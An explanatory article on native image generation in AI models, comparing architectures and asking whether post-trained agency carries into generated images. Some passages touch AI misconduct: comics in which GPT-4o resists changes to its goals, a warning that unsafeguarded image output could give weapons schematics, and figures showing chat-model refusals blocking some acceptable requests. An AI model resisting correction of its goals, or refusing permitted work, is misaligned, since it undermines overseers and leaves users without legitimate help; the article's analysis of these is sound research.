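# Native image generation in assistant models, and whether the images inherit the model's agency

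## From separate image generators to assistants that draw

In native image generation, a multimodal language model (one that handles pictures as well as text) produces images itself, rather than a separate text-to-image model producing them from a written prompt. In March 2025, OpenAI made this the standard way to produce images in ChatGPT, replacing its image model DALL-E, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI brings native image generation to ChatGPT*. Google had released a similar function for its Gemini models shortly before.

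Companies turn language models into assistants partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for results, and many people describe the resulting assistants as agents. If the assistant now draws the pictures, they may be an agent's work in a way that DALL-E's were not. Agency here means choosing outputs because of their expected effect on some goal, so that the choice would change if the effect did.

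An image that depicts a plan differs from an image made in pursuit of one. OpenAI warned in 2025 that GPT-4o's image output, without safeguards, could "provide schematics and instructions for making weapons", a passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *Fun With GPT-4o Image Generation*. Such a schematic is dangerous because of what a reader can do with it, whether or not the model had any aim in drawing it. In *Show, not tell*, Daniel Tan and the pseudonymous eggsyntax got GPT-4o to draw comics in which it resists changes to its goals, but the comics do nothing to prevent such changes. By contrast, a poster for a river clean-up might show only a heron and a date. If an assistant picked the heron because it expected a heron to bring more volunteers than a heap of litter would, and would have picked the litter had it expected the reverse, then the poster is a means to an end even though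 it depicts no plan. A drawn plan is weak evidence that the model is pursuing it, since a model can draw a schemer as easily as it can write one into a story.

### How a diffusion model makes a picture

Most separate image generators are diffusion models. Their training starts from finished pictures and spoils them. In the version that the *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report* (2026) sets out, known as flow matching, the training program mixes a picture x₀ with random noise ε in a proportion t:

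xₜ = (1 − t)x₀ + tε

At t = 0 the mixture is the clean picture, and at t = 1 it is pure noise. The network receives the mixture, the value of t and a numerical encoding of the caption, and estimates ε − x₀, the direction from the picture to the noise. The program measures the squared error, adjusts the network's weights slightly, and repeats this over many pictures and noise levels. Many different pictures could produce the same noisy mixture, so the network learns to point towards the average of the noise-free images consistent with it, as *Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models* (2026) explains.

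Making a new picture means running the process backwards. The program starts from a field of pure noise, obtains the network's estimate v of the direction, takes a small step towards the clean side, and does the same again from the new position:

xᵢ₊₁ = xᵢ + (tᵢ₊₁ − tᵢ)v

Each step changes the whole canvas, so no part of the picture comes first, and after the last step the noise has become an image. The network learns which pictures go with which captions. The basic training objective does not account for a picture's effect on the people who see it.

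### Tokens, for words and for patches

A language model works on tokens, which are word pieces from a fixed list. Given all the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every candidate for the next one. The program samples a candidate, appends it and runs the model again. This is autoregressive generation, and the probability of a whole sequence is the product of the steps:

p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · …

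Training raises the probability that the model gives to the token that comes next in real documents. The survey *Unified Multimodal Understanding and Generation Models* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the same formula for images, provided the image is first turned into a sequence.

An image tokenizer converts a picture into tokens that a language model can process. In *Studying Image Tokenizers as Visual Languages in Unified Multimodal Models*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) used pictures of 256 by 256 pixels. An encoder network turns each picture into 256 vectors (16 times 16). The tokenizer matches each vector to the nearest entry in a codebook, a learned list of up to 16,384 patterns, and uses that entry's number as the image token. Li and colleagues added the codebook entries to the vocabulary of Qwen3, a family of language models from Alibaba, along with two special tokens that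 mark where an image begins and ends. The model can then learn to predict pieces of a picture the way it predicts pieces of words.

A separate component, the image decoder, turns the tokens back into pixels. Each token is a choice among 16,384 entries, which carries 14 bits, so 256 tokens hold 448 bytes, while the raw pixels of the same picture take up nearly 200,000 bytes. The decoder has to supply the remaining detail from its own training, so, roughly speaking, it determines how the picture looks close up, while the language model determines what is in it.

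### What the two stages of training do

Pretraining teaches a model to predict data on a very large scale. Li and colleagues took language models already pretrained on text and continued pretraining them on up to 60 million more samples, about 53 million of which paired an image with text. A model that has only been pretrained has no settled role. Given a request for a poster, it may well continue with a second request, because some documents are lists of requests. Some researchers call such a model a simulator, meaning that it reproduces the processes and characters in its data without having goals of its own.

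Post-training turns this predictor into an assistant. Developers usually begin by training it on examples of good answers, which is still a form of imitation. Li and colleagues used 4.9 million examples and stopped at this stage. In reinforcement learning, the model instead makes several complete attempts at a task, and a person, a program or another model scores them. The training program then makes the tokens of the better attempts more probable. This adjusts the model's policy, the rule a system uses to pick its next action. In a language model, the policy is the probability distribution over next tokens.

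Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ToolArtist*, use a common recipe in which each attempt competes with the others in its group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

A positive advantage raises the probability of every token the model produced in that attempt, and a negative one lowers it. The calculation uses the attempt's score rather than an example answer, regardless of how closely the attempt resembles anything in the data. This is the main reason to think reinforcement learning might produce something other than a mimic.

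### The same poster, ordered twice

Suppose that somebody asks a chat assistant for a poster for Saturday's river clean-up, and adds that it should get people to come.

In the older arrangement, the chat model writes a prompt for another model. *AgentWeave* (2026), a paper on running such systems efficiently, describes a typical sequence in which one call to a language model expands the short request into a fuller description and another breaks that description down into objects, regions and layout. The program then passes the result to a diffusion model, which makes the picture. ChatGPT did something similar with DALL-E. Lambert (2025) recalls in *GPT-4o's images and lessons from native input-output multimodality* that GPT-4o rewrote the user's prompt in more detail before passing it on.

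In this arrangement, the chat model sends the image generator only text. Anything the chat model had worked out about volunteers but left out of the prompt is lost, and it is hard to say which model caused a mistake. Lambert mentions pictures that contained elephants after the user had asked for none. Developers can reduce these problems by letting the chat model see the result. In *GenAgent* (2026), a multimodal model calls a separate generator, judges the picture and tries again, and reinforcement learning rewards it for the quality of the final image. That model pursues a good picture in a fairly plain sense, but it relies on a separate generator to make it.

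In the newer arrangement, the assistant continues the sequence after the user's words, perhaps with some text first, by producing a token that opens an image, then the image tokens one after another, then a token that closes it. The decoder then renders the image. Every image token can depend on the entire conversation, including earlier pictures. Mowshowitz quotes a user who pasted OpenAI's whole launch announcement, some 4,000 words, into ChatGPT and asked for a poster about it.

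ToolArtist goes further than most systems. Its model reasons in text, searches for facts and reference pictures, writes a caption, and then produces the image tokens itself. It can also take its own picture as input, find a fault and draw again. Zhao and colleagues contrast this with agents that write a prompt and leave the drawing to an outside generator. They conclude, "Image generation is therefore a part of the agent policy."

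*BLIP3o-NEXT* (2025) uses the word "native" even for designs that join an autoregressive model to a diffusion model, so the term does not imply that a single model produces the whole image. Lambert relays a guess that GPT-4o also works this way, with a diffusion stage finishing a rough autoregressive draft.

### The inheritance argument

If an assistant draws in the newer way, one can argue that its pictures carry whatever agency its training gave it. The inheritance argument has four premises:

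1. The network that draws is the network that went through post-training.
2. Reinforcement learning gives that network some agency.
3. What the network learned in that training governs its images as well as its text.
4. If so, no separate question about the agency of image generators is left.

No single author appears to have stated the whole argument, which combines positions that different people hold, mostly on narrower questions. Zhao and colleagues come closest. Their system, ToolArtist, satisfies premises 1 and 3 more or less by design, because one network produces the reasoning and the image tokens, and the reward adjusts both. But they use "agent" as an engineering term for a system that selects actions and calls tools, which leaves premise 2 open. Because ToolArtist is a research system built to have these properties, it is evidence that they are possible, but not that ChatGPT or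 Gemini has them.

Premise 1 is an engineering claim that a company could settle by publishing a diagram. It would be false of any product that uses a separately trained image generator. It would also be false, though less visibly, if the image model were a copy of the language model that branched off before the assistant training, because the copy would lack the training that matters. The image decoder raises a question of degree. *Unified Multimodal Autoregressive Modeling with Shared Context* (2026), from Fudan University and Alibaba's Qwen team, presents a model that goes through pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The model predicts the visual tokens, and a diffusion decoder makes the pixels. One could test how much such a decoder contributes by holding the tokens fixed and running it many times from different noise. If the heron and the headline stay the same and only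 the feathers change, the post-trained network did the drawing in the sense that counts, but if the wording or the bird changes, the decoder did a good part of it.

Several writers reject premise 2. *An Agent or a Tool?* (2025), an article in the journal *Contemporary Aesthetics*, grants that AI can be described as an agent but holds that the description must also account for events better than its rivals do, especially when human agents are involved. The Oxford Internet Institute's *AI is not an agent, AI is a tool* ties agency to forethought and reserves it for the person in control. If they are right, the images have no agency to inherit. But neither objection says much about what a reward does to a network, and part of the dispute is over what "agent" means. Under the thinner definition given above, one could test for agency by changing which output serves the goal, keeping the surface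 of the request the same, and seeing whether the model's choice follows. A choice that stays the same points to habit. Chess shows why the type of training might matter. In the discussion of *Agents, Tools, and Simulators*, its authors observe that a system can act agentically without simulating an agent, and they mention a network that learns to imitate grandmasters' moves. A network that learned only from wins and losses would have no grandmaster to imitate.

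The argument probably depends on premise 3, because a network can have different characters in text and in pictures. Lambert leans towards the premise. He thinks the most important effect of native output is that a company can bring a model's images into line with the rest of its behaviour and character training. eggsyntax, commenting on the GPT-4o comics, considers several explanations without settling on one. Image output might be like a base model inside the trained one, with no pressure on it towards a persona. Or it might come under implicit pressure simply because text and images share most of the network's circuitry. He also compares image output to a model's written reasoning, which takes on some of the final answer's manner even when training scores only the answer.

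If a model's text and images answered the same questions in systematically different ways, that would count against the premise, unless the conventions of comics or posters explained the difference. So would evidence that a model's knowledge does not carry over to its images. *Does Understanding Inform Generation in Unified Multimodal Models?* (2025) examines this narrower problem. If what a model understands does not shape what it draws, there is less reason to expect that its goals do. The captions in ToolArtist complicate the question. When a model writes a description before it draws, it may make all its goal-directed choices in the description, and the image tokens may merely carry them out. The images would then be an agent's work in the same sense as when an assistant prompted a separate image generator, and using a single network would have added little. Testing this would require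 keeping the caption fixed, changing the goal, and checking whether the picture changes.

Premise 4 would make an older debate irrelevant. In a forum thread, *Why does AGI need a utility function?*, the opening post argued that DALL-E would not be dangerous however clever it became, because it "would just get really good at making pictures." One reply doubted even that, arguing that a more intelligent DALL-E would only match the distribution of its training images more closely. The habit of treating image models as less dangerous continued after DALL-E. Mowshowitz normally reads a new model's system card, the safety document that accompanies it, for catastrophic risks and alignment, but he set this aside for GPT-4o's images, writing "This is an image model." If the inheritance argument is sound, that distinction no longer made sense, because the image model was GPT-4o itself.

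But separate generators still exist, and developers now apply reinforcement learning to them too. The *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report* and *Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models* both concern such generators. Training for reward moves a diffusion model away from the distribution of its training images and towards images that score higher on the reward, so the reply in the forum thread no longer describes it. These generators have no assistant to inherit agency from, so whether this change amounts to agency is a question about the generator itself. Premise 4 could also fail for the assistants, if their images showed goal-directed choices that their text does not.

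## Four ways to join a language model to an image generator

Researchers usually sort these systems by how they generate images. *Illuminating Unified Multimodal Model for Free-form Interleaved Text-Image Generation* (2026) uses three groups: autoregressive models, diffusion models, and hybrids that generate text autoregressively and images by diffusion. *DiFuse* (2026) uses much the same groups. This sorting does not help much with premise 1 of the inheritance argument, that the network that draws is the network that went through post-training. That premise depends on how far the language model takes part in the drawing, and the hybrids differ in this. In BAGEL, the image side has access to the language side in every layer, while in BLIP3-o the language side passes a fixed number of vectors to a diffusion model, which does the rest.

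*Emerging Properties in Unified Multimodal Pretraining* (Deng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) introduced BAGEL and described three designs that differ in this respect. A fourth is the older arrangement, in which a chat model writes a prompt.

| Design | Weights that text and images share | What passes from language to image | Where the random choices happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared tokens | The whole transformer, though not the image decoder | Everything earlier in the sequence | In the sampling of each image token |
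| Shared attention | The whole transformer, or none of it if text and images have separate weights | Internal vectors, in every layer | In the starting noise |
| Passed vectors | None in the diffusion model that draws | Internal vectors, handed over to a separate model | In the starting noise, and in the image tokens if the language model samples any |
| Written prompt | None | Text | In the wording of the prompt, then in the generator's noise |

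### Shared tokens

In the shared-token design, a single transformer predicts text tokens and image tokens alike. If t₁ … tₙ are the tokens of a request and v₁ … vₘ are the codes of a picture, the probability of the pair is

p(text, image) = ∏ᵢ p(tᵢ | t₁ … tᵢ₋₁) × ∏ⱼ p(vⱼ | t₁ … tₙ, v₁ … vⱼ₋₁)

The same weights compute every factor, for words and for patches. *Transfusion* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2024) traces the approach to work from 2021 and takes Chameleon, a 2024 model, as the standard open version of it.

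*Emu3* (2024) shows that the design requires little beyond an ordinary language model. Its developers kept the general architecture of models such as Llama 2 and mainly just enlarged the vocabulary. They trained the 8-billion-parameter model from scratch on text, images and video. The only loss, or measure of error, in pretraining was the usual one for next-token prediction. A typical training document contains a caption, then the image's resolution in plain text, then the image tokens. In some documents the caption comes last, so that the model also learns to describe images. Because one image takes up thousands of tokens, the developers halved the weight of image tokens in the loss to stop them from dominating it.

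The number of tokens and the size of the codebook limit how much of a picture the transformer can settle. An image coded as 1,024 tokens from a codebook of 8,192 carries at most

1,024 × log₂ 8,192 = 1,024 × 13 = 13,312 bits

or 1,664 bytes. Emu3 allows more. It uses 4,096 tokens for an image of 512 by 512 pixels, with a codebook of 32,768, which comes to 61,440 bits. These figures are ceilings, and a model would reach them only if every code were equally likely at every position. Once a model has produced the tokens for the top half of a heron, few continuations are plausible, so its real choices amount to far fewer bits.

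*Emu3.5* (2025), from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, describes a successor to Emu3 with 34.1 billion parameters. Its codebook has 131,072 entries, so each token carries up to 17 bits, but it uses a quarter as many tokens per image as Emu3. A 512 by 512 pixel image takes 1,024 tokens, or at most 17,408 bits. That is less than a third of Emu3's maximum, so the decoder has more to fill in. The developers also offer an optional diffusion decoder, which takes the same tokens, doubles the resolution and improves fine detail, especially in lettering and faces. On the river clean-up poster, the transformer would choose the heron and place the date, but this decoder would influence whether the date was legible.

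The network assigns an explicit probability to each candidate image token before the program samples one. An experimenter could therefore compute how likely a particular poster was under each of two goals without generating thousands of posters, which makes this design convenient for testing whether a model's goals affect its images.

*LaViDa-R1* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents a variant that starts from a sequence of blanks and fills in many positions at a time, over several passes, for both text and images. One can then only estimate the probability of a finished sequence, not calculate it exactly. The reasoning and the answer take shape together, so an emerging picture can alter the reasoning that is supposed to lead to it. Emu3.5 has a fast mode that also fills in image tokens in parallel, which makes generating each image about 20 times faster, but it still writes text one token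 at a time.

Premise 1 can be literally true of a shared-token model, apart from the decoder. But the design does not guarantee this, and the premise seems false of Emu3. Its developers trained two versions from the same pretrained model. They trained one to draw, first on selected pictures, with the loss applied only to the image tokens, and then on people's preferences between pictures. They gave the other instruction training so that it could answer questions about images. The two versions have the same architecture, but the one that draws did not receive the instruction training.

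One round of fine-tuning covers Emu3.5's various tasks, and reinforcement learning then updates the same weights. The fast mode needs another short round of training after that, on a few billion tokens, so its weights differ from the ones reinforcement learning produced, though probably only slightly.

### Shared attention

Turning a picture into codes loses information. Zhou and colleagues avoided this in Transfusion by representing each picture as a grid of continuous vectors, produced by an autoencoder, a network that compresses pictures. The program places the vectors between two markers in the text sequence, and one transformer, with up to 7 billion parameters, processes the words and vectors together.

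During training, the program adds noise to the patches. The transformer has to predict the next token wherever there is text, and the noise wherever there is a picture. The combined loss is

L = L_text + λ · L_image

L_text = average of −log p(tᵢ | everything before tᵢ)

L_image = average of ‖ε − ε̂(xₜ, t, context)‖²

Here ε̂ is the network's estimate of the added noise ε, and xₜ is again the noisy picture. Zhou and colleagues set the balance λ to 5. Both losses adjust the same transformer weights. Excluding the autoencoder, the parts that serve only pictures make up under 0.5% of the parameters in the simplest version and 3.8% in the largest model with more elaborate image layers.

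The model writes text until it samples the marker that opens an image. The program then appends a block of pure noise, and the transformer removes the noise over 250 steps, overwriting the previous version each time. A closing marker then returns the model to writing text. Words can attend only to what came before them, but image patches can attend to both earlier and later patches in the same image. Allowing this in a small version of the model lowered its FID score from 61.3 to 20.3. FID measures how far a set of generated images is from a set of real ones, so lower is better.

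Zhou and colleagues compared Transfusion with models trained on Chameleon's recipe and found that Transfusion reached the same FID with about one thirty-fourth of the computation. It also learned text more efficiently, which surprised them because both recipes treat text in the same way. They suggest that image tokens may compete with words in the output distribution, or that diffusion leaves more of the network free for language, but they did not test either explanation. In small models, adding diffusion lowered accuracy on a set of language tests by 2.0 points, and adding image tokens lowered it by 3.0 points. A company that wants its assistant to generate images with the same weights has to accept some such loss or make up for it elsewhere.

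In BAGEL, Deng and colleagues dealt with the competition between the two tasks by giving image generation its own weights. They started from the language model Qwen2.5 and duplicated all of its trainable parameters. The original set handles text and the features the model uses to recognise images, and the copy handles the patches of the picture the model is generating. BAGEL has 14 billion parameters in total, of which 7 billion are active for any one token.

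The two sets exchange information through attention. In a transformer, each position in the sequence gathers information from other positions, taking more from those scored as more relevant. In BAGEL, the two sets share this attention operation in every layer, so a patch of the unfinished heron can gather information from the words of the request even though different weights processed the words.

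In a comparison at 1.5 billion parameters, this version learned better than both a fully shared transformer and one with only part of each layer duplicated. The gap was largest on image generation. Deng and colleagues think the two objectives may push the weights in different directions, at least at that scale. If they are right, engineers have some reason to avoid the design that would make premise 1 most literally true.

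If a company trained BAGEL further on text alone, the image weights would play no part in the computation and so would not change. The pictures might well change anyway, because the image side reads vectors that the retrained language side produces. *Transfer between Modalities with MetaQueries* (Pan, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) describes a related system, LMFusion, whose developers trained the image side alongside a language model whose weights they kept frozen.

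Some evidence suggests that BAGEL's image side uses information from its language side. Deng and colleagues removed the input picture's recognition features, which only the language side processes. Scores on a standard editing benchmark hardly changed, but scores on a set of edits that required reasoning fell by 16%. This result concerns the understanding of a picture, and does not show whether a goal or a disposition would pass to the image side in the same way.

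In BAGEL, the randomness comes from the starting noise. Liu, He and Li (2026) note in *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* that models of its kind usually follow a deterministic path from noise to picture. Given the same request and the same noise, such a model produces the same poster every time. The noise comes from a fixed distribution that is independent of the request.

I think the network sets the odds of the heron appearing rather than the litter, so it would be a mistake to attribute the choice to the noise alone.

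The network determines which starting points end in a heron, and training that favours herons enlarges that set. The network therefore sets the odds of a heron, as it does with shared tokens. A shared-token model gives its odds as explicit numbers, but here the simplest way to find them is to generate many posters and count how many contain a heron.

### Passed vectors

A developer who already has a good language model and a good diffusion model can connect them without rebuilding either. Pan and colleagues, most of them at Meta, did this with what they call MetaQueries. They left understanding to the language model and generation to the diffusion model.

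The program feeds a fixed number of extra vectors, the queries, into the language model along with the user's request. The queries start as random numbers, and training adjusts them until the language model's outputs at those positions contain the information needed to generate the image. A smaller network, the connector, translates these outputs into the form the diffusion model expects, and the diffusion model generates the image from them instead of from an encoded caption. Training uses 25 million captioned images and the ordinary denoising loss, and the language model stays frozen.

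Pan and colleagues tested how much freezing the language model worsens the generated images, using a small model with 0.5 billion parameters. They scored the images on GenEval, which checks whether the objects in a picture, and their number, colours and positions, match the request.

| What they trained, besides the queries and connector | GenEval | DPG-Bench (longer prompts) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither model | 0.56 | 75.35 |
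| The language model only | 0.58 | 78.97 |
| The diffusion model only | 0.61 | 76.66 |
| Both models | 0.61 | 79.39 |

Training the language model helped somewhat with long prompts and hardly at all with short ones. Replacing the learned queries with random ones had a larger effect, lowering the GenEval score from 0.56 to 0.35. A language model that was never trained to generate images seems to already represent most of what these tests require, provided that something extracts it. But the tests measure how well images follow a prompt, so they give little evidence about anything else the vectors might carry.

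The vectors can carry information that the request doesn't state. When Pan and colleagues asked for the national flag of the country where Yellowstone National Park is, the system drew the flag of the United States. In the written-prompt design, an assistant would normally name the country in its prompt, but here the country didn't appear in any intermediate text. The researchers attribute the result to the frozen language model's knowledge and reasoning.

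Deng and colleagues object that this design compresses the whole context into a small number of vectors. The comparison above used 64 vectors of 896 numbers each, or 57,344 numbers in total. That is a lot for a five-word request, but a 4,000-word conversation has to fit into the same 64 vectors. If an assistant's reasons for choosing a heron are scattered over a long conversation, some of them may be lost.

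The frozen version gives a mixed result for premise 1. Connecting the image generator leaves the assistant's post-training intact, which isn't guaranteed when a single set of weights is trained on both tasks. But the network that draws the image has had none of that post-training, and the post-trained network only supplies its input.

*BLIP3o-NEXT* describes a system that gives the language model a larger role in making the image. An autoregressive model initialized from Qwen3 samples 729 image tokens for a 384 by 384 pixel picture, and a diffusion model then makes the final image. The developers trained the two models together, with a loss that adds the token-prediction error to the diffusion error, so the diffusion model is not a wholly separate product.

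The diffusion model in this system receives the vectors that the autoregressive model computed at the code positions, not just the codes themselves. These vectors can hold information about the request that the codes leave out, so the ceiling in bits from the worked example does not apply here. It does apply to Emu3.5's optional diffusion decoder, which receives only codes. When the task is to edit a picture, the diffusion model also receives compressed features from the original that bypass the language model. Randomness enters twice, first when the tokens are sampled and then through the diffusion noise.

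*BLIP3o-NEXT* contrasts this design with Qwen-Image, Alibaba's 2025 image model, which joins a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model to a 20-billion-parameter diffusion model. In Qwen-Image the language model mainly encodes the request, and the diffusion model does most of the generation. Both designs pass vectors to a diffusion model, but in the first the language model drafts the picture beforehand. Premise 1 is much closer to the truth for a system of that kind, if its autoregressive part is also the assistant.

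### Written prompts

When a chat model writes a prompt for a separate image generator, as ChatGPT did with DALL-E, some of the randomness in the image comes from sampling the words of the prompt, and the rest comes from the generator's noise.

Text can in principle carry as much information as image codes. Emu3.5's text vocabulary has 151,854 entries, so each token can carry up to about 17.2 bits, and an 800-token prompt could match the 1,024 image codes in the worked example. Real prose is predictable and uses only a fraction of this capacity, and it is a poor way to specify the position of every feather. More importantly, how the generator interprets the words depends on its own training, so if an assistant requests "an inviting heron", the generator determines what inviting looks like.

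The generator may contain a language model of its own. According to the University of Virginia's *image generation guide*, FLUX.2, a model with 32 billion parameters, uses the language model Mistral Small to encode its prompts. It therefore passes vectors internally, much as Qwen-Image does. If a chat assistant sends a prompt to FLUX.2, Mistral Small, rather than the assistant, produces the vectors used to make the image. A diagram of the image generator would not show this unless it also identified which language model is the assistant.

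### What "native" covers, and which designs lead

Developers use the word "native" for three of the four designs. *Emu3.5* uses it in its subtitle for a shared-token model. Deng and colleagues write that BAGEL "natively supports" understanding and generation. *BLIP3o-NEXT* uses it for systems that pass vectors, including Qwen-Image. *Argus-Unified* (2026) is stricter and describes a separate diffusion model on top of a pretrained vision-language model as "loosely coupled" rather than fully unified.

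The word "native" therefore doesn't settle whether premise 1 is true. In Emu3.5 or Transfusion, the premise can be true of nearly the whole network that generates the image. In BAGEL, it can be true of the language weights while the image weights have had different training. With MetaQueries, it is true only of the network that supplies the diffusion model's input. Deng and colleagues describe the techniques behind GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 as undisclosed, so "native" in a product announcement could refer to any of these designs.

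*DiFuse* observes that information in these designs mostly flows from understanding to generation, and that systems rarely reuse the internal states of drawing for understanding. This shared feature suits the inheritance argument, because whatever the language side has acquired can at least influence the picture.

Among open models in 2026, the designs that share the most weights do not appear to lead. Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard*, which covers models up to September 2026, ranks Qwen-Image-2.1 first among open-weight models, with a rating of 1,035. Ideogram 4.0 follows at 1,011 in its highest-quality setting, and FLUX.2 [dev] has 1,000. Arena (2026) also ranks Qwen-Image-2.1 as the best open model in its art category, where BAGEL comes last of 88. The first Qwen-Image passed vectors to a large diffusion model, but the rankings do not show whether Alibaba kept that design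 for version 2.1.

Among the more clearly integrated open models, Tencent's HunyuanImage 3.0 Instruct ranks highest on Artificial Analysis's list, with a rating of 994. *Illuminating Unified Multimodal Model for Free-form Interleaved Text-Image Generation* classes HunyuanImage as a hybrid of autoregression and diffusion. Janus-Pro, a shared-token model from January 2025, is rated only 532. Emu3.5, another shared-token model, is not on the list, but its developers report results comparable to those of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, rated 986. A shared-token model might therefore do considerably better than Janus-Pro's rating suggests.

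These rankings are weak evidence about the designs, because the models also differ in age, size and training data. BLIP3o-NEXT found that most architectural choices gave comparable results, and it argues that the quality and scale of the data are decisive. The paper also observed in 2025 that diffusion models were doing more of the work in these systems. If that trend has continued, the language model has been doing less of the drawing in many open systems, even as more of their developers call them native.

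## Which model draws the picture in ChatGPT and Gemini

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), published when GPT-4o's image output launched, comes close to asserting premise 1. It contrasts the new system with DALL-E, a diffusion model, and calls it "an autoregressive model natively embedded within ChatGPT". It adds that image generation lies deep in GPT-4o's architecture and can therefore use everything GPT-4o knows. OpenAI had already evaluated GPT-4o under its Preparedness Framework, a procedure for assessing dangerous capabilities, and ran no further evaluations under it for the image generator. That makes sense if OpenAI regarded the image generator as GPT-4o with another kind of output.

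Elsewhere in the addendum, though, OpenAI describes two components. A "primary chat model" reads the request and, because of its safety post-training, can refuse to start image generation. Otherwise, it calls the "4o image generation tool", and filters check the prompt before the tool draws anything. A model that continued its reply in image tokens would not need to call a tool. But a company might use a tool call for convenience even if the tool runs on the same weights, so the wording does not refute premise 1.

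OpenAI also tested the system without the chat model's refusals, using thousands of conversations in which outside testers had tried to get forbidden pictures. With only the filters on prompts and finished images, the system avoided a policy violation 95.5% of the time. Adding the chat model's refusals raised this to 97.1%, but lowered the share of acceptable requests the system fulfilled from 94.1% to 85.6%. On prompts that resembled ordinary use, the refusals made almost no difference. The assistant's training affects what ChatGPT draws through these refusals, but they happen before any drawing begins. We can't tell from these figures whether the part that drew the pictures had any caution of its own, because the filters were running in both conditions.

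OpenAI post-trains the image output in some way. It reports in the addendum that when a prompt described an individual without giving a gender, men made up 79% of the people GPT-4o drew, compared with 86% for DALL-E 3. It hoped to improve the balance partly by adding more diverse examples to the "post-training mixture". On the launch page (published in Danish as *Præsentation af 4o-billedgenerering*, 2025), OpenAI partly credits aggressive post-training for the model's visual fluency. It doesn't explain in either place whether this was the training that made GPT-4o an assistant or a separate round for pictures.

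### The whiteboard

The launch page also shows a realistic image of a woman writing on a glass whiteboard, and the prompt that produced it. The prompt specifies the notes on the board, which begin, "Suppose we directly model p(text, pixels, sound) with one big autoregressive transformer". The listed advantages include wide knowledge of the world, better lettering and a "unified post-training stack". The listed drawbacks are that the types of data differ in how much information they carry and that the amount of computation does not adapt. The proposed fixes are to model compressed representations and add a powerful decoder. A diagram in the corner runs from tokens to a transformer, then to diffusion, then to pixels.

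Taken literally, the notes describe the shared-token design with a diffusion decoder, much like Emu3.5 with its optional decoder. Premise 1 could then be true of everything except the decoder. However, the notes are text that OpenAI asked its model to draw, and they open with "Suppose". They may well be a hint to people in the field, but OpenAI does not present them as a specification of GPT-4o. "Unified post-training stack" is also ambiguous. It could mean that one round of training shapes words and pictures together, as the inheritance argument requires, or only that engineers can use the same software and methods for both.

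In another OpenAI example, somebody pasted in a program that displays a banner with the words "I am 4-o" and asked for an image of what it meant to the model. To draw a sensible answer, the system has to work out what the program does. A language model that draws could do this directly, but a chat model could also read the code and describe the banner to a separate image generator. Examples of impressive understanding fit both designs, so they can't settle premise 1.

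The guess that Lambert relayed, of a diffusion stage that finishes an autoregressive draft, matches the whiteboard. In *GPT-ImgEval*, Yan and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to distinguish images made by diffusion models from those made by autoregressive models, and it classified GPT-4o's images as diffusion output. They inferred that GPT-4o combines an autoregressive model with a diffusion-based decoder. Such a classifier probably relies on fine texture, most of which comes from the decoder. The result is therefore reasonable evidence about the decoder but much weaker evidence about which network laid out the picture, and it has no bearing on how OpenAI trained that network.

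### A separate line of image models

A month after the launch, OpenAI released the image generator as gpt-image-1 through its API, an interface that lets other programs use its models. *Introducing our latest image generation model in the API* (2025) describes it as "the natively multimodal model that powers this experience in ChatGPT". OpenAI charged $5 per million tokens for text input, $10 for image input and $40 for image output. It listed no price for text output, so the model as sold seems to have produced only images.

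The prices also roughly indicate how many tokens a picture used. At $40 per million output tokens, a high-quality square picture, which cost about 19 cents, used at most 4,750, and a low-quality one, which cost about 2 cents, used at most 500. A token count that rises with quality is consistent with an autoregressive generator, although a company can bill in tokens for any kind of model.

OpenAI's later announcements no longer presented the image generator as part of GPT-4o. *The new ChatGPT Images is here* (December 2025) attributed ChatGPT's pictures to "our new flagship image generation model", which developers could use as GPT Image 1.5. Versions 2.0, 2.5 and 2.6 followed in April, September and November 2026. OpenAI had offered developers the system it called native to GPT-4o as gpt-image-1, which it shut down on October 23, 2026.

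According to OpenAI's *Image generation* guide for developers, a developer can send a prompt straight to a GPT Image model. To make pictures within a conversation, the developer picks an image model and a "mainline model", OpenAI's term for a conversational model such as GPT-5.5 or GPT-6 Astra. The mainline model calls the image model as a tool, and decides when to call it unless the developer forces a call. It also rewrites the prompt automatically, according to OpenAI's page on the tool.

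The sample request on that page is for a "gray tabby cat hugging an otter with an orange scarf", which leaves it slightly unclear which animal has the scarf. In the sample rewrite, the otter is wearing it, both animals are "cute and friendly", and the style is warm and heartwarming. The mainline model makes these minor decisions in text, and they are the same kind of decision as choosing a heron for the river clean-up poster.

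Developers can combine a supported mainline model with any of five image models. GPT-Image-2.5 Sunburst, for example, cannot be the same network as both GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, and nothing in the interface suggests that it is the same as either. For pictures made this way, premise 1 therefore seems to be false if it refers to the mainline model. A weaker version of the premise may still be true, because OpenAI could have built Sunburst from a copy of one of its language models that had already been trained as an assistant. The picture would then come from a close relative of the assistant. OpenAI has not disclosed whether Sunburst began as a copy of a language model or, if it did, at what stage of training the copy was made.

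As with DALL-E, a chat model writes a prompt for a model that draws. The newer image models also take earlier pictures as input, and OpenAI lets them choose whether to edit a picture already in the conversation or start a new one. OpenAI does not specify how much of the conversation's text they receive besides the rewritten prompt. That would matter for a request like the one Mowshowitz quoted, in which a user pasted in a 4,000-word announcement. The image model might receive the whole announcement, or only the prompt the mainline model wrote from it.

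ChatGPT could work differently from the API, but OpenAI uses the same terms for both. OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0 describes classifiers that examine a request before it goes to "the image generation model", and a monitor that checks everything the "image generation tool" receives. It does not list the assistant's own refusals, which came first in the 2025 safeguards.

### Who does the thinking in thinking mode

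ChatGPT Images 2.0 was OpenAI's first image model with thinking capabilities, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Images 2.0 With Thinking Capabilities and Better Text Rendering* (2026). When a user selects thinking mode, the system works out the structure of the task and, if necessary, looks up current information on the web before it draws. It can also make a series of up to eight images with the same characters and objects, according to heise online's *ChatGPT gets new image AI that thinks along and researches the web*. For the clean-up poster, it might first look up the stretch of river and the birds that live there, then choose a layout.

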